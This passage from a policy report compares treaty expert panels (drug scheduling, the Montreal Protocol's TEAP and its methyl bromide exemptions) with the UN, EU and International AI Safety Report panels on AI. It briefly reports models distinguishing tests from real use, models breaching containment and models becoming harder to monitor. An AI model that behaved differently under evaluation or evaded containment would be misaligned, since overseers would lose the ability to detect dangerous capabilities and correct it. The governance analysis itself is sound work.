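| How a new listing binds | 1961: all parties on notice. 1971: all after 180 days, with a partial opt-out | After a year, except for parties that opt out or have chosen to ratify each listing | Only parties that ratify | All member states, normally after 180 days |
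| Typical time | About 6 months from recommendation to effect under the 1961 convention; 20 months to several years from first detection | About 4 years from proposal to listing, then at least 1 more to bind | Often about 26 months from adoption to first effect, and years more for many countries | About 1 year if nobody objects; 20 months for the Novichoks |

None of these bodies has both a right to start the process and a treaty rule that governments must finish it. WHO comes closest because it can start the process, and the Commission's practice of voting on its recommendations mostly makes up for the missing treaty rule. The Stockholm committee, like the OPCW's board, has to wait for a government to raise an issue, so it never reviews a chemical that no government will sponsor.

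The drug system also adds by far the most substances to its lists. The Commission added six at its March 2025 session, according to UNODC, and three in March 2026, while the Montreal Protocol's parties have not agreed to add an ozone-depleting substance since 1999. The procedure does not explain all of this speed, because some of the difference comes from the subject. Isotonitazepyne, like the Novichoks, had no lawful producers to protect. When WHO gave advice on cannabis, the Commission took almost two years to decide and was almost evenly divided.

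The Stockholm Convention is a fairer test of what a duty to decide can achieve when a control costs somebody money. Farmers relied on chlorpyrifos and companies sold it, but governments still listed it four years after the proposal, using exemptions to reach agreement. Lesotho's request on nitrous oxide, which also affects farmers, failed within a single meeting, although it asked only for an assessment.

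## Industry experts on panels and the risk of capture

A company has more to gain from influencing a panel when governments must act on what the panel finds. The makers of n-propyl bromide could tolerate a recommendation that nobody had to respond to, whereas the committee reviewing chlorpyrifos could oblige governments to make a decision. The last of the five conditions, that a panel's judgement is independent of those regulated, is therefore harder to meet when its recommendations trigger government decisions.

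TEAP is a good test case because people from the regulated industries sit on its committees and co-chair some of them. Scholars disagree about whether their presence helped the ozone treaty work or stalled part of it.

### What counts as capture

A panel is captured when its agenda, evidence or conclusions are steered toward the interests of those it assesses. A panel may reach a conclusion that suits a company because the company is right, so a convenient finding doesn't prove capture by itself. A critic has to show that the panel would probably have reported something different without the interested party's influence.

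A strong opinion is not capture. An agronomist who thinks strawberry growers cannot manage without fumigants may be wrong, but might think the same if nobody made money from fumigants. Nor is industry experience capture, though it can narrow a person's sense of what is practical. Government pressure is harder to distinguish from capture. A government that votes against a finding has overruled the panel without capturing it, because everyone can still read the finding. Pressure becomes capture when it changes what the panel reports and the government is defending an activity the panel is there to assess.

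The most familiar form of capture is steering a panel's conclusions. Signs of it would be a finding that changes although the data have not, members who divide according to who employs them, or a run of forecasts, not just one, that all err in the industry's favour.

Keeping a matter off the agenda leaves less evidence of capture, because there is no report to criticise. An outsider would have to find a subject within the panel's remit that others had raised with decent evidence but the panel had not taken up, and then find out who had objected to it. The dropped request for feedstock data in 2025 is not an example, because governments blocked it and the panels had wanted more guidance.

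A company without a seat on a panel can still capture it by controlling the evidence, even if every member is honest. The company can withhold its records or pay for the only studies that address a question. Refused requests for data would be evidence of this. A large mismatch between what companies report and what others measure, as with HFC-23, would be grounds for suspicion, though it would not show who was responsible.

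### TEAP's rules on conflicts of interest

Governments adopted TEAP's current rules in 2012, in decision XXIV/8, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes. Members serve in a personal capacity, regardless of who nominated them. They may not represent an outside interest before the panel, accept significant gifts from anyone likely to deal with the panel, or profit from private information they learn there.

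Under these rules, a member has a conflict of interest if a current interest of theirs, or of their partner or dependant, creates an unfair advantage for a person or organisation, or if a reasonable person would think that the interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity, or appears to. Members must declare potential conflicts every year and report any material change within 30 days. The declaration covers patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and advice to governments, as well as who pays for the member's work on TEAP. A strong opinion explicitly does not count as a conflict, and members with different views and employers are expected to balance one another.

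A member may decline to disclose something for reasons of national security, a court case, future patent rights or commercial or government confidentiality, but must say so and then take no part in discussions or decisions on related topics. This sensible rule stops an employee who withholds a company secret from helping to write the panel's conclusions on the same subject, provided the employee admits that there is a secret.

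When somebody raises a possible conflict of interest, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it themselves. They can consult a small group of officials who chair the treaty's meetings, and TEAP can ask for an outside mediator. If that fails, TEAP can recuse one of its own members from a defined area of work by a three-fourths vote that excludes that member. Committee co-chairs can recuse an ordinary committee member on their own authority, and TEAP decides any appeal by the same three-fourths majority. Recusal can be partial, allowing a member to join the discussion but not the decision.

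On a panel of 22, recusing a member would take 16 of the other 21 votes, so six members could block it. Dismissing a member from TEAP takes two-thirds, or 15 of 22. Oddly, removing a member takes fewer votes than keeping them out of one discussion, although a dismissed member can appeal to governments.

The ban on observers at meetings keeps lobbyists out of the room, though anyone may submit information and the panel can agree to hear them in person. The ban also prevents outsiders from seeing who argued for what. They see drafts only if the panel shares them, so if a committee changes its mind, they have to rely on the published report.

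### What the rules leave out

The rules apply only to current interests. A member who left a chemical company last year and kept no stake in it will usually have no conflict under them. The same is true of a member who hopes to join a company next year, unless they have already applied.

Funding is another weak point. Members are volunteers, and in July 2026 TEAP told governments that experts struggle to get travel funding from their own governments. The Secretariat normally pays only for experts from developing countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Most experts from richer countries must therefore pay for themselves or find a government, employer or other sponsor.

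The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* reproduces some members' declarations from early 2025. A co-chair of the fire suppression committee was a full-time engineer at Collins Aerospace, which makes fire suppression systems for aircraft and paid for most of the co-chair's committee work. A co-chair of the foams committee was director of global climate policy at Trane Technologies, which also paid for that co-chair's work. A co-chair of the refrigeration committee consulted for Chemours, a maker of refrigerants, and two industry associations covered the travel. Some funding also came from government, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employed one of TEAP's overall co-chairs and paid for that co-chair's participation.

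None of this breaks the rules, and anyone can read the declarations. Governments can use them to see which way a conclusion might lean, but disclosure does not change who can afford to take part. The rules are aimed mainly at members who might steer a conclusion, and they do little about subjects that nobody raises and nothing about data held by companies with no employee on the panel.

### Why industry experts helped to end CFCs

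Most scholars of the ozone treaty think that industry experts made its committees effective. The sociologist Gareau (2010) sets out their case in *A critical review of the Montreal Protocol* but is more sceptical. Scholars including Peter Haas and Edward Parson regard the committees as a main force behind the end of CFCs, because committee members found technical solutions to problems with the substitutes. Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman traced the network of experts who did this work.

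In 1989 the organisers kept CFC producers out because they expected obstruction. Producers later joined the committees, though not TEAP itself, and the organisers told Parson that the obstruction never came.

The committee on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, could not agree at first on ending production because no substitute was perfect, and it proposed a 60% cut instead. But only a small fraction of the halon people bought was ever used on a fire. Users could avoid needless discharges and draw on large existing stocks, so producers were able to stop making halons by 1993, long before substitutes were fully on the market. People who knew how users handled their equipment were the most likely to see that this was possible.

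Commercial interest also helped. DuPont and ICI, two of the largest CFC producers, had stopped their research on substitutes in 1981, and DuPont changed its policy only when it expected regulation. From then on, the largest producers stood to gain from a ban, because they could absorb the cost of switching more easily than smaller rivals and some of the new gases brought returns up to ten times those of CFCs. They therefore had good reason to tell a committee that substitutes worked.

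The producers had less reason to look for substitutes that somebody else would sell. Many of the new gases were HCFCs, which also destroy ozone, and in 1990 governments set only a non-binding date of 2040 for ending their use. Gareau gives no example of a committee member suppressing a better option. Still, the CFC record is evidence only that producers will help replace a product when they can sell the replacement, not that industry experts are trustworthy in general.

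### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a fumigant that kills pests in soil before planting. California's strawberry growers and Florida's tomato growers accounted for about half of US use in 1991. Governments brought it under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. By 1994, the methyl bromide committee of the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) had 65 members, including people from the companies that made the fumigant. These companies had no replacement to sell. Jonathan Banks, then a co-chair of the committee, remarked that the industry therefore had "no business interest in alternatives".

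Manufacturers and many users now obstructed the committee, as the organisers had once expected CFC producers to do. According to Parson, they fought to make its 1994 report conclude that no alternatives existed, and attacked the report when it came out. They mostly failed, and the report, though vague, put the uses with no viable alternative at less than 10% of 1991 consumption. The following year TEAP recommended a smaller committee, and wanted to consider whether its experts represented companies that sold alternatives. By 1998 the committee reported alternatives for 95% of uses, and said that no crop needed the chemical.

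Governments had meanwhile agreed that developed countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, apart from critical uses. The test for a critical use was looser than the one for CFCs and halons. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a use of CFCs or halons was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, whereas a use of methyl bromide was "critical" if losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption. Both tests required that no technically and economically feasible alternative was available, but an alternative to methyl bromide counted only if it also suited the user's crops and circumstances. Each government judged whether its own growers faced a market disruption.

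A government sends its request in January. The committee publishes a first recommendation around May, takes further information from the government, and makes a final recommendation before the year-end meeting.

The United States made by far the largest exemption request for 2005. In mid-2003 the committee recommended rejecting the part for strawberry fields, citing more than 200 studies in which alternatives had done very well. This account comes from *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau 2017). Gareau attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2008 and recorded the speeches. In November 2003 the American delegation warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that made progress in international bodies possible, which Gareau calls nearly a threat to withdraw. In March 2004, at a special meeting called to settle the dispute, the committee's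 speaker backed an American suggestion and recommended granting the exemptions. The European Union's delegate complained that the committee was making recommendations as if at an auction.

The United States received almost 10,000 tonnes. It had requested 39% of its 1991 level, and governments approved 37%. In November a campaigner from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had told delegates that the committee found inadequate support for two-thirds of the request. By this account, the committee had found adequate support for only about 13% of the 1991 level.

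The table combines worldwide figures from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) with US figures from the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

| Year of use | Requested, all countries (tonnes) | Approved, all countries (tonnes) | Requested, US (% of 1991 level) | Approved, US (% of 1991 level) |
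|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 39 | 37 |
| 2006 | 15,600 | 13,400 | 35 | 32 |
| 2007 | 10,700 | 9,160 | 29 | 26 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 23 | 21 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 19.5 | 16.7 |

The United States got about 90% of what it asked for. Its 1991 level was roughly 25,000 tonnes, which implies that all other countries together got 70% to 80%. Either American pressure or better-documented American requests would explain the difference.

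### Whether the committee was captured

Gareau argues that the exemptions put the market position of a few hundred strawberry growers ahead of the ozone layer, and that the United States picked the studies that suited it. His best evidence is about who controlled the information. The California Strawberry Commission, which represented the growers, helped pay for the university research on market disruption behind the American case. Studies that assumed growers would lose methyl bromide all at once predicted high costs, while a study that assumed a gradual withdrawal predicted low ones. In 2004 two campaign groups, NRDC and the Environmental Investigation Agency, showed delegates photographs and video of American stockpiles totalling almost 6,000 tonnes, which governments had not taken into account when they granted exemptions.

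Information on stocks is still poor. TEAP estimated in 2024 that unreported stocks might total about 1,000 tonnes worldwide. Only countries that apply for exemptions must report their stocks, and the committee does not know what happened to the stocks that earlier applicants declared.

There are good replies to Gareau, some of which he makes himself. The growers had real difficulty switching to alternatives. California limited how much of one alternative fumigant they could use in each township, some farms had unsuitable terrain, and methyl iodide, the replacement many were waiting for, left the market in 2012 because of its toxicity. The exemptions also shrank every year in the table. American strawberry growers stopped using methyl bromide in 2016, and the only request for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in Canada. The exemptions delayed the end of methyl bromide in American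 strawberry fields by about eleven years but did not become permanent.

Later evidence on costs mostly favours the critics. Mayfield and Norman, whom Gareau cites, found that California's strawberry yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose while methyl bromide use fell. The industry was therefore too pessimistic about a gradual withdrawal. But growers had exemptions throughout those years, so their success does not show what would have happened if they had lost the chemical completely in 2005.

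Whether the committee itself was captured depends mostly on what happened between mid-2003 and March 2004, when it reversed a recommendation while a powerful government was hinting that it might leave the treaty. This looks like the first sign of steered conclusions, a finding that changes when the data have not, but the data may have changed. The United States argued that the committee had underestimated local difficulties, and if that claim came with new information, the committee was right to look again. Gareau does not report what information the committee received. The committee's members were divided over whether the exemptions were legitimate.

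On this evidence, the producers on the committee tried to capture it in the 1990s and failed, and a government acting for its growers probably succeeded, at least in part, in 2004. TEAP's present rules would have done little to stop that. They forbid members to take instructions from governments, but recusing a member does not help when the whole committee is under pressure. Governments had also written the loose test for critical uses, which made the American case much easier to argue.

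Gareau's criticism in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide* (2015) is more qualified. He calls the Protocol the most successful global environmental agreement in history, but warns that even there participants may put profit and politics ahead of precaution.

### The July 2026 questions about PFAS and restructuring

PFAS, also known as forever chemicals, are a large family of fluorine compounds, many of which last a very long time in the environment. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a presentation to the ozone treaty's governments in November 2025 noted that nearly a third of the gases the treaty controls can be classed as PFAS.

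TEAP objected to that label eight months later. In July 2026 it told governments that "forever chemicals" wrongly implies long-term harm, and that people mistakenly think all PFAS are as persistent and toxic as PFOA and PFOS, two notorious members of the family. It said concern about those two had led to broad regulations, which could limit the supply of gases that the treaty controls and of their substitutes, particularly for fighting fires. TEAP wanted jurisdictions to align their rules more closely and consider the properties and uses of each chemical.

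The European Union, which was preparing its own proposal on PFAS, questioned TEAP about this. TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral" and was not singling out any country, although it did consider how policies might affect the move to substitutes. It was also working with the treaty's other two panels on trifluoroacetic acid, a breakdown product of some refrigerants, and considering all the available evidence on the acid's toxicity.

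TEAP had a legitimate reason to raise PFAS. Aircraft still depend on halon 1301, and one candidate substitute for halons counts as a PFAS under the broader definitions. The fire suppression committee reported that the aviation industry will not commit to this chemical without some certainty that it will remain usable for 12 to 25 years. TEAP would have failed governments by leaving that out. PFAS also differ widely in toxicity.

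But asking regulators to align their rules is hard to distinguish from recommending a policy, which TEAP's terms of reference forbid. The request also matched the commercial interests of some members' employers and clients, which make fluorinated gases or equipment that uses them. Independent chemists might well have said the same about the differences between PFAS, so this match does not show capture. A better test will be whether TEAP's account of trifluoroacetic acid agrees with that of the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, whose members are mainly scientists who study how ultraviolet light affects living things and chemicals.

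At the same meeting, governments discussed whether to reorganise TEAP's committees, which they had first considered in 2010. TEAP had asked the committees whether they needed restructuring. When the United States questioned this, TEAP admitted that there might have been some bias. The refrigeration committee told delegates that it was working extremely well. This was a problem whether or not any company was involved, because TEAP was in effect assessing itself, and the conflict-of-interest rules deal with the interests of individual members. Governments could address this by questioning TEAP in public and making the decision themselves, but in July they disagreed about what to change and postponed the discussion to their next meeting.

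### What limited capture

Rival commercial interests seem to have protected the CFC committees from capture better than any rule did. Some of the companies involved would profit if substitutes worked, so a member who claimed that nothing could replace CFCs could expect a challenge from people who knew enough to refute the claim. The methyl bromide producers had no such rivals among themselves. Gareau describes the two kinds of committee as otherwise very similar, which makes the comparison useful. It is still imperfect, because farms vary more than factories do and the growers who used methyl bromide had a powerful government on their side.

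Rivalry also has limits, because competing companies may still share an interest, as makers of fluorinated gases do in a narrow definition of PFAS. On that subject, the useful rivals would be companies that sell fluorine-free alternatives. The body that appoints a panel therefore has to ask who would lose from a particular finding and whether anyone on the panel would gain from the opposite one, which it cannot learn by counting the members from industry.

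The prospect of regulation also mattered. DuPont had little reason to help replace CFCs until it expected governments to restrict them. Methyl bromide users, by contrast, could hope for another exemption each year, and every exemption made finding alternatives less urgent.

In both cases, evidence that outsiders could check made capture harder. A company that buys a substitute refrigerant soon finds out whether it works. Scientists can use air monitoring to test companies' emissions figures without the companies' help, and campaigners could photograph stockpiles missing from official figures. AI developers control much more of the evidence about their products, so this protection would be harder for an AI panel to get.

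The risk of capture also depends on what governments ask a panel. Researchers in many countries can test whether a substitute kills soil pests, and the methyl bromide committee had more than 200 studies to draw on. But whether losing methyl bromide would disrupt the market for a particular group of growers depends on local costs and yields, which the growers know best. By making market disruption a criterion for exemptions, governments gave the people who wanted them more control over the evidence.

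## The AI panels that exist and what they are allowed to do

The dispute over methyl bromide centered largely on a loose test that governments had written years earlier. The founding documents of today's AI panels may prove as important, because they largely settle three of the five conditions: whether a panel may raise a gap without being asked, whether anyone must then decide on it, and whether the decision soon becomes binding.

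The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel are both international groups. The European Union has also appointed a panel to help enforce its AI law, and that panel is the only one of the three that can oblige an official body to respond.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government says that 30 countries agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the subject. According to the UK government, an interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

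An Expert Advisory Panel advises the chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member. The panel gave technical feedback on a draft written by a separate team of more than 30 people. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and gives operational support. Staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio works, help run the secretariat.

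Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft of the second edition. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues say the writers considered the reviewers' comments and used them where appropriate, so a developer can argue against a finding before publication but cannot remove it. The UK government, the report's sponsor, says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first edition. To check this, an outsider would need to see what the companies asked for and which requests the writers accepted.

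The founding procedures, which the UK government published, make the chair ultimately responsible for the Safety Report and give the chair the final say in decisions about it. TEAP works by consensus, so a determined minority has some power to soften a finding. No government's nominee has that power over the Safety Report, but the report depends heavily on the chair's judgement.

The procedures also require the report to stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. The report could still point out a gap in a ban that states what harm it is meant to prevent, because it would be stating a fact if it said that a practice outside the ban causes the same harm. If the ban's aim is vague, somebody has to decide whether the ban was meant to cover that kind of practice, and a policy-neutral report would probably leave that decision to governments.

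The report can address any issue within its subject without a request, but that subject has narrowed. The second edition covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and only the risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, so a gap in a ban on discriminatory hiring software would now be for the UN panel to raise.

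The second edition reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An AI control list that sets a threshold score for each capability could therefore miss a model that belongs on it.

Yearly publication soon proved too slow, so in October 2025 the report's team began issuing short Key Updates between editions, which can mention new gaps without waiting for the next edition. The foreword to the first, from DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, explains that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. A second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed in November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

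The report's future after February 2026 is unclear. The organisers do not appear to have announced a third edition. The founding procedures covered only the two versions of the first report and told the secretariat to explore options for continuing. The future of the summits that receive the report is not much more secure. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), including Bengio, note that the series has hosts through 2028 but still relies on informal governance, agendas set by the host, and an ad hoc secretariat. They argue for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings alongside the public ones.

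Nobody is required to respond to the report. The founding procedures provide for readers but no decision-maker, and the summits keep no list of prohibitions that a finding could change. The report meets the second condition as long as somebody keeps publishing it. It fails the third, and the fourth doesn't apply because there is no decision to take effect.

### The UN panel's members

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. In 2024 governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital technology. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the panel on 26 August 2025. Governments adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the General Assembly.

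The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

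Governments voted on the panel's members in February 2026, and the United States objected. The General Assembly appointed them anyway, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The objection does not prevent the panel from publishing, and two of its members are American. But companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If either country's government rejects the panel, the panel's findings are less likely to lead to a rule that covers these companies.

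Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and keep the disclosure up to date once appointed. Unlike TEAP's rules, the resolution has no recusal procedure, and it does not bar employees of AI companies. According to Minkara, some members come from the private sector.

Money is another possible route for influence. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources. It also encourages governments, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, so an AI developer could lawfully help fund the panel that assesses it. The UN must publish these contributions.

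### What the UN panel may raise

The UN panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which may include thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". This lets the panel act on its own initiative, and its power to do so is broader than TEAP's because it can choose both subjects and timing. The brief on the Hugging Face breach was an early use of this power.

The resolution confines the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot report a gap in a ban on autonomous weapons. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also excludes military chemical and biological misuse, though it does discuss misuse by criminals and terrorists. This boundary may be hard to keep to, because the same model could help military users as well as criminals and terrorists.

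The panel released this report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. This rule is looser than unanimity and probably helped 40 people from nearly as many countries finish so quickly. It also makes it hard to tell which findings some members doubted.

A red line that covers only models could miss harm from agents. The panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because tests of a model alone can miss how the model behaves in use. It adds that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge when many agents interact.

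The panel plans further briefs, including ones on child safety, the environment, and how well governance instruments work. It has counted more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to company commitments, and reports that they rarely include a way to measure their real-world effect. The brief on instruments would be a natural place to compare existing bans with what current systems do and to describe what the bans do not cover. The panel has not committed to this, but it says it is ready to take on new tasks from governments, so a government could suggest it.

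"Non-prescriptive" leaves some room for interpretation. The preliminary report calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists critical, and describes a UN-based one as a promising option. Since the panel is itself a UN body, this is close to recommending more work for its parent organization. The advice may well be good, and the report names the existing alternatives, but a panel with a policy-neutral mandate will continue to face this problem, as TEAP did when it asked regulators to align their rules on PFAS.

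According to the United Nations (2026), the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### What the Global Dialogue can do with the findings

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its yearly report. Governments, companies and other interested groups meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They may discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the preliminary report's release.

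The resolution does not let the Dialogue adopt a rule, keep a list of prohibitions or require a government to respond to a finding. The ozone treaty's governments ignored several warnings from their experts, but they met as a body that could change the control list. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait. UN News' *'The science is here'* quotes him as adding, "What we do with it is now up to all of us."

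The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can comment on the panel's work at these sessions, but the resolution does not ask them to decide anything. The Assembly could pass a resolution about a finding, as it can on almost any subject, but it would not normally be binding.

The panel's findings have one route to a negotiated text. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, in New York, must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. According to the United Nations, these understandings and the panel's own reports will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins that year. A gap that the panel described in early 2027 might appear in an agreed list of priorities by the end of the year, though that would be some way short of a prohibition.

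The same review may decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Governments that dislike its findings will have a chance to narrow its mandate well before the members' term ends in 2029. The panel keeps its right to raise a gap, but its members have a reason to be careful about which ones they raise first.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a panel with a narrower job. The panel's experts help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They also help the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

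The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country may have more than three. The Commission appointed a full 60 on 1 June 2026 and publishes their names and declarations of interest. Eleven members, including two Americans, come from outside the EU and those three countries. Most members work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

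The EU panel's independence rules are stricter than the UN panel's or TEAP's. During their term, members may not be employed by a provider of AI systems or models, such as OpenAI, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. TEAP, by contrast, allows a refrigerant company's employee to co-chair a committee.

The rule covers only the term of office, so a member may have left a developer the month before joining. It also covers only the expert's own contracts, so a member could work for a testing company whose clients include developers. Members must declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising, which should reveal such a link. The AI Office can then leave the person off a particular task.

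Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of this EU panel. Others have roles in more than one body, including Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who advised on the Safety Report and belong to the UN panel. This overlap is useful because someone who notices a gap in one role can take it to whichever body is best placed to raise it. But governments should not treat agreement between two of the bodies as two independent opinions.

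### The qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Under *Article 90* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the "systemic risk" class, which carries the heaviest duties. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

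An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons. Members may start preparing one at any time without a request, so the panel has an own-initiative power. The number of members who have to agree rises with the seriousness of the step:

| Step | Members who must agree, out of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a public hearing to gather evidence | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
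| Asking the Commission to demand information from a developer | 20 | The AI Office may refuse, but must give reasons |
| Sending a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office must decide whether to act |

The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, which discourages them from preparing alerts on their own initiative. An expert who spends weeks on such an alert does so unpaid, and then has to persuade 30 colleagues.

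The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide whether to launch any of three kinds of measure. It can demand documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model, or request changes such as steps to reduce a risk. It must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before launching any of them. If it decides against all three, it must close the alert.

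The AI Office therefore has to decide whether to act but does not have to act, because Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, sounds firmer, saying that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble helps lawyers interpret a law and does not create duties, so the "may" in Article 90 probably takes precedence.

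Two details weaken the deadline. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The rules also require the AI Office to explain why it has refused a request for information, but not why it has closed an alert, so a developer's critics might never learn why it took no action.

Even so, none of the chemical or drug panels can force an answer in two weeks. The AI Office's panel also reports to a single office with staff, while the others report to conferences of governments. The office is not large, and its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

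### Whether the panel has sent one

The panel does not appear to have sent an alert. The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work, the latest from 25 November 2026, do not mention one. These accounts are not conclusive, because the rules let the Commission withhold the panel's opinions to protect trade secrets and do not make clear whether it must publish an alert.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full powers to investigate developers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so for the first ten of those twelve months there was nobody to send an alert.

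Since then the panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

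This may explain the lack of an alert. An alert makes the AI Office consider using its powers, and in this case it was already using them. The panel's power to issue alerts would matter more if the AI Office were reluctant to investigate a company and most of the panel disagreed. Nobody has yet seen how it works in that situation. The panel met in person for the first time only on 23 November, and was still deciding what its initial work should cover.

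### A model is not a practice

The AI Act also lists prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. This list is the closest thing in EU law to a set of red lines. A qualified alert concerns a model, and neither the alert nor the AI Office's decision on it changes the list.

The difference matters because many harmful practices do not depend on any particular model. Suppose companies begin using chatbots to find out which customers are recently bereaved and sell them things they would otherwise refuse, and the existing bans turn out not to cover this. A company could do it with any of dozens of models, including small ones far below the threshold for systemic risk. The panel would struggle to say which model posed the "concrete identifiable risk". If it picked one, the AI Office could make that model's developer add safeguards, but the companies could switch to another model.

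Alerts work better for a danger that comes from a model's own abilities, and they can also change something that resembles a control list. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Alerts are therefore a way to catch a powerful model that needed so little computing to train that it fell below the 10²⁵ threshold.

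For that purpose, the EU panel satisfies the second condition and much of the third, and does fairly well on the fourth. A designation binds the developer without ratification by any country. However, the two-week limit covers only the decision on whether to launch a measure, and the panel's rules set no deadline for completing an evaluation or a designation.

The panel is in much the same position as the other two when a prohibition is missing. Its members can work on other tasks on their own initiative, so they could write an opinion explaining that a practice was missing from the list. The panel's rules do not require the AI Office to answer such an opinion and set no deadline for an answer.

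### Who would have to answer today

Agents built on several companies' models could together cause serious harm even though each model passes its own tests and no existing ban describes what the agents did. The UN panel has warned about this kind of gap. All three panels could raise it, leaving aside whether they could get the evidence without the developers' help.

The UN panel could do so most easily. It could publish a brief as soon as its members broadly agreed, and governments could discuss it at the next Dialogue or ignore it. The Safety Report's team could issue another Key Update if it still has the money and staff, and no government would have to respond.

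The EU panel would first have to connect the harm to at least one specific model, which is difficult when the harm comes from how several models interact. If 31 members agreed that the panel had made that connection, the AI Office would have two weeks from receiving a complete alert to launch a measure or close the matter. The AI Office is the only institution that any of the three panels can oblige to respond. Its response would be about the model, and the alert would not require anyone to reconsider the list of prohibited practices.

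## Whether an AI panel can find gaps without depending on developers

Even a panel with an ideal mandate can report only the gaps it has evidence of, and AI developers hold most of the evidence about AI. A panel will therefore find it hard to meet the first of the five conditions, that it can see a gap, without endangering the fifth, that its judgement is independent of the companies it assesses. An outside review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best test so far of how much a developer will show people it does not employ, and how much it will let them disclose.

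### What a panel would need to see

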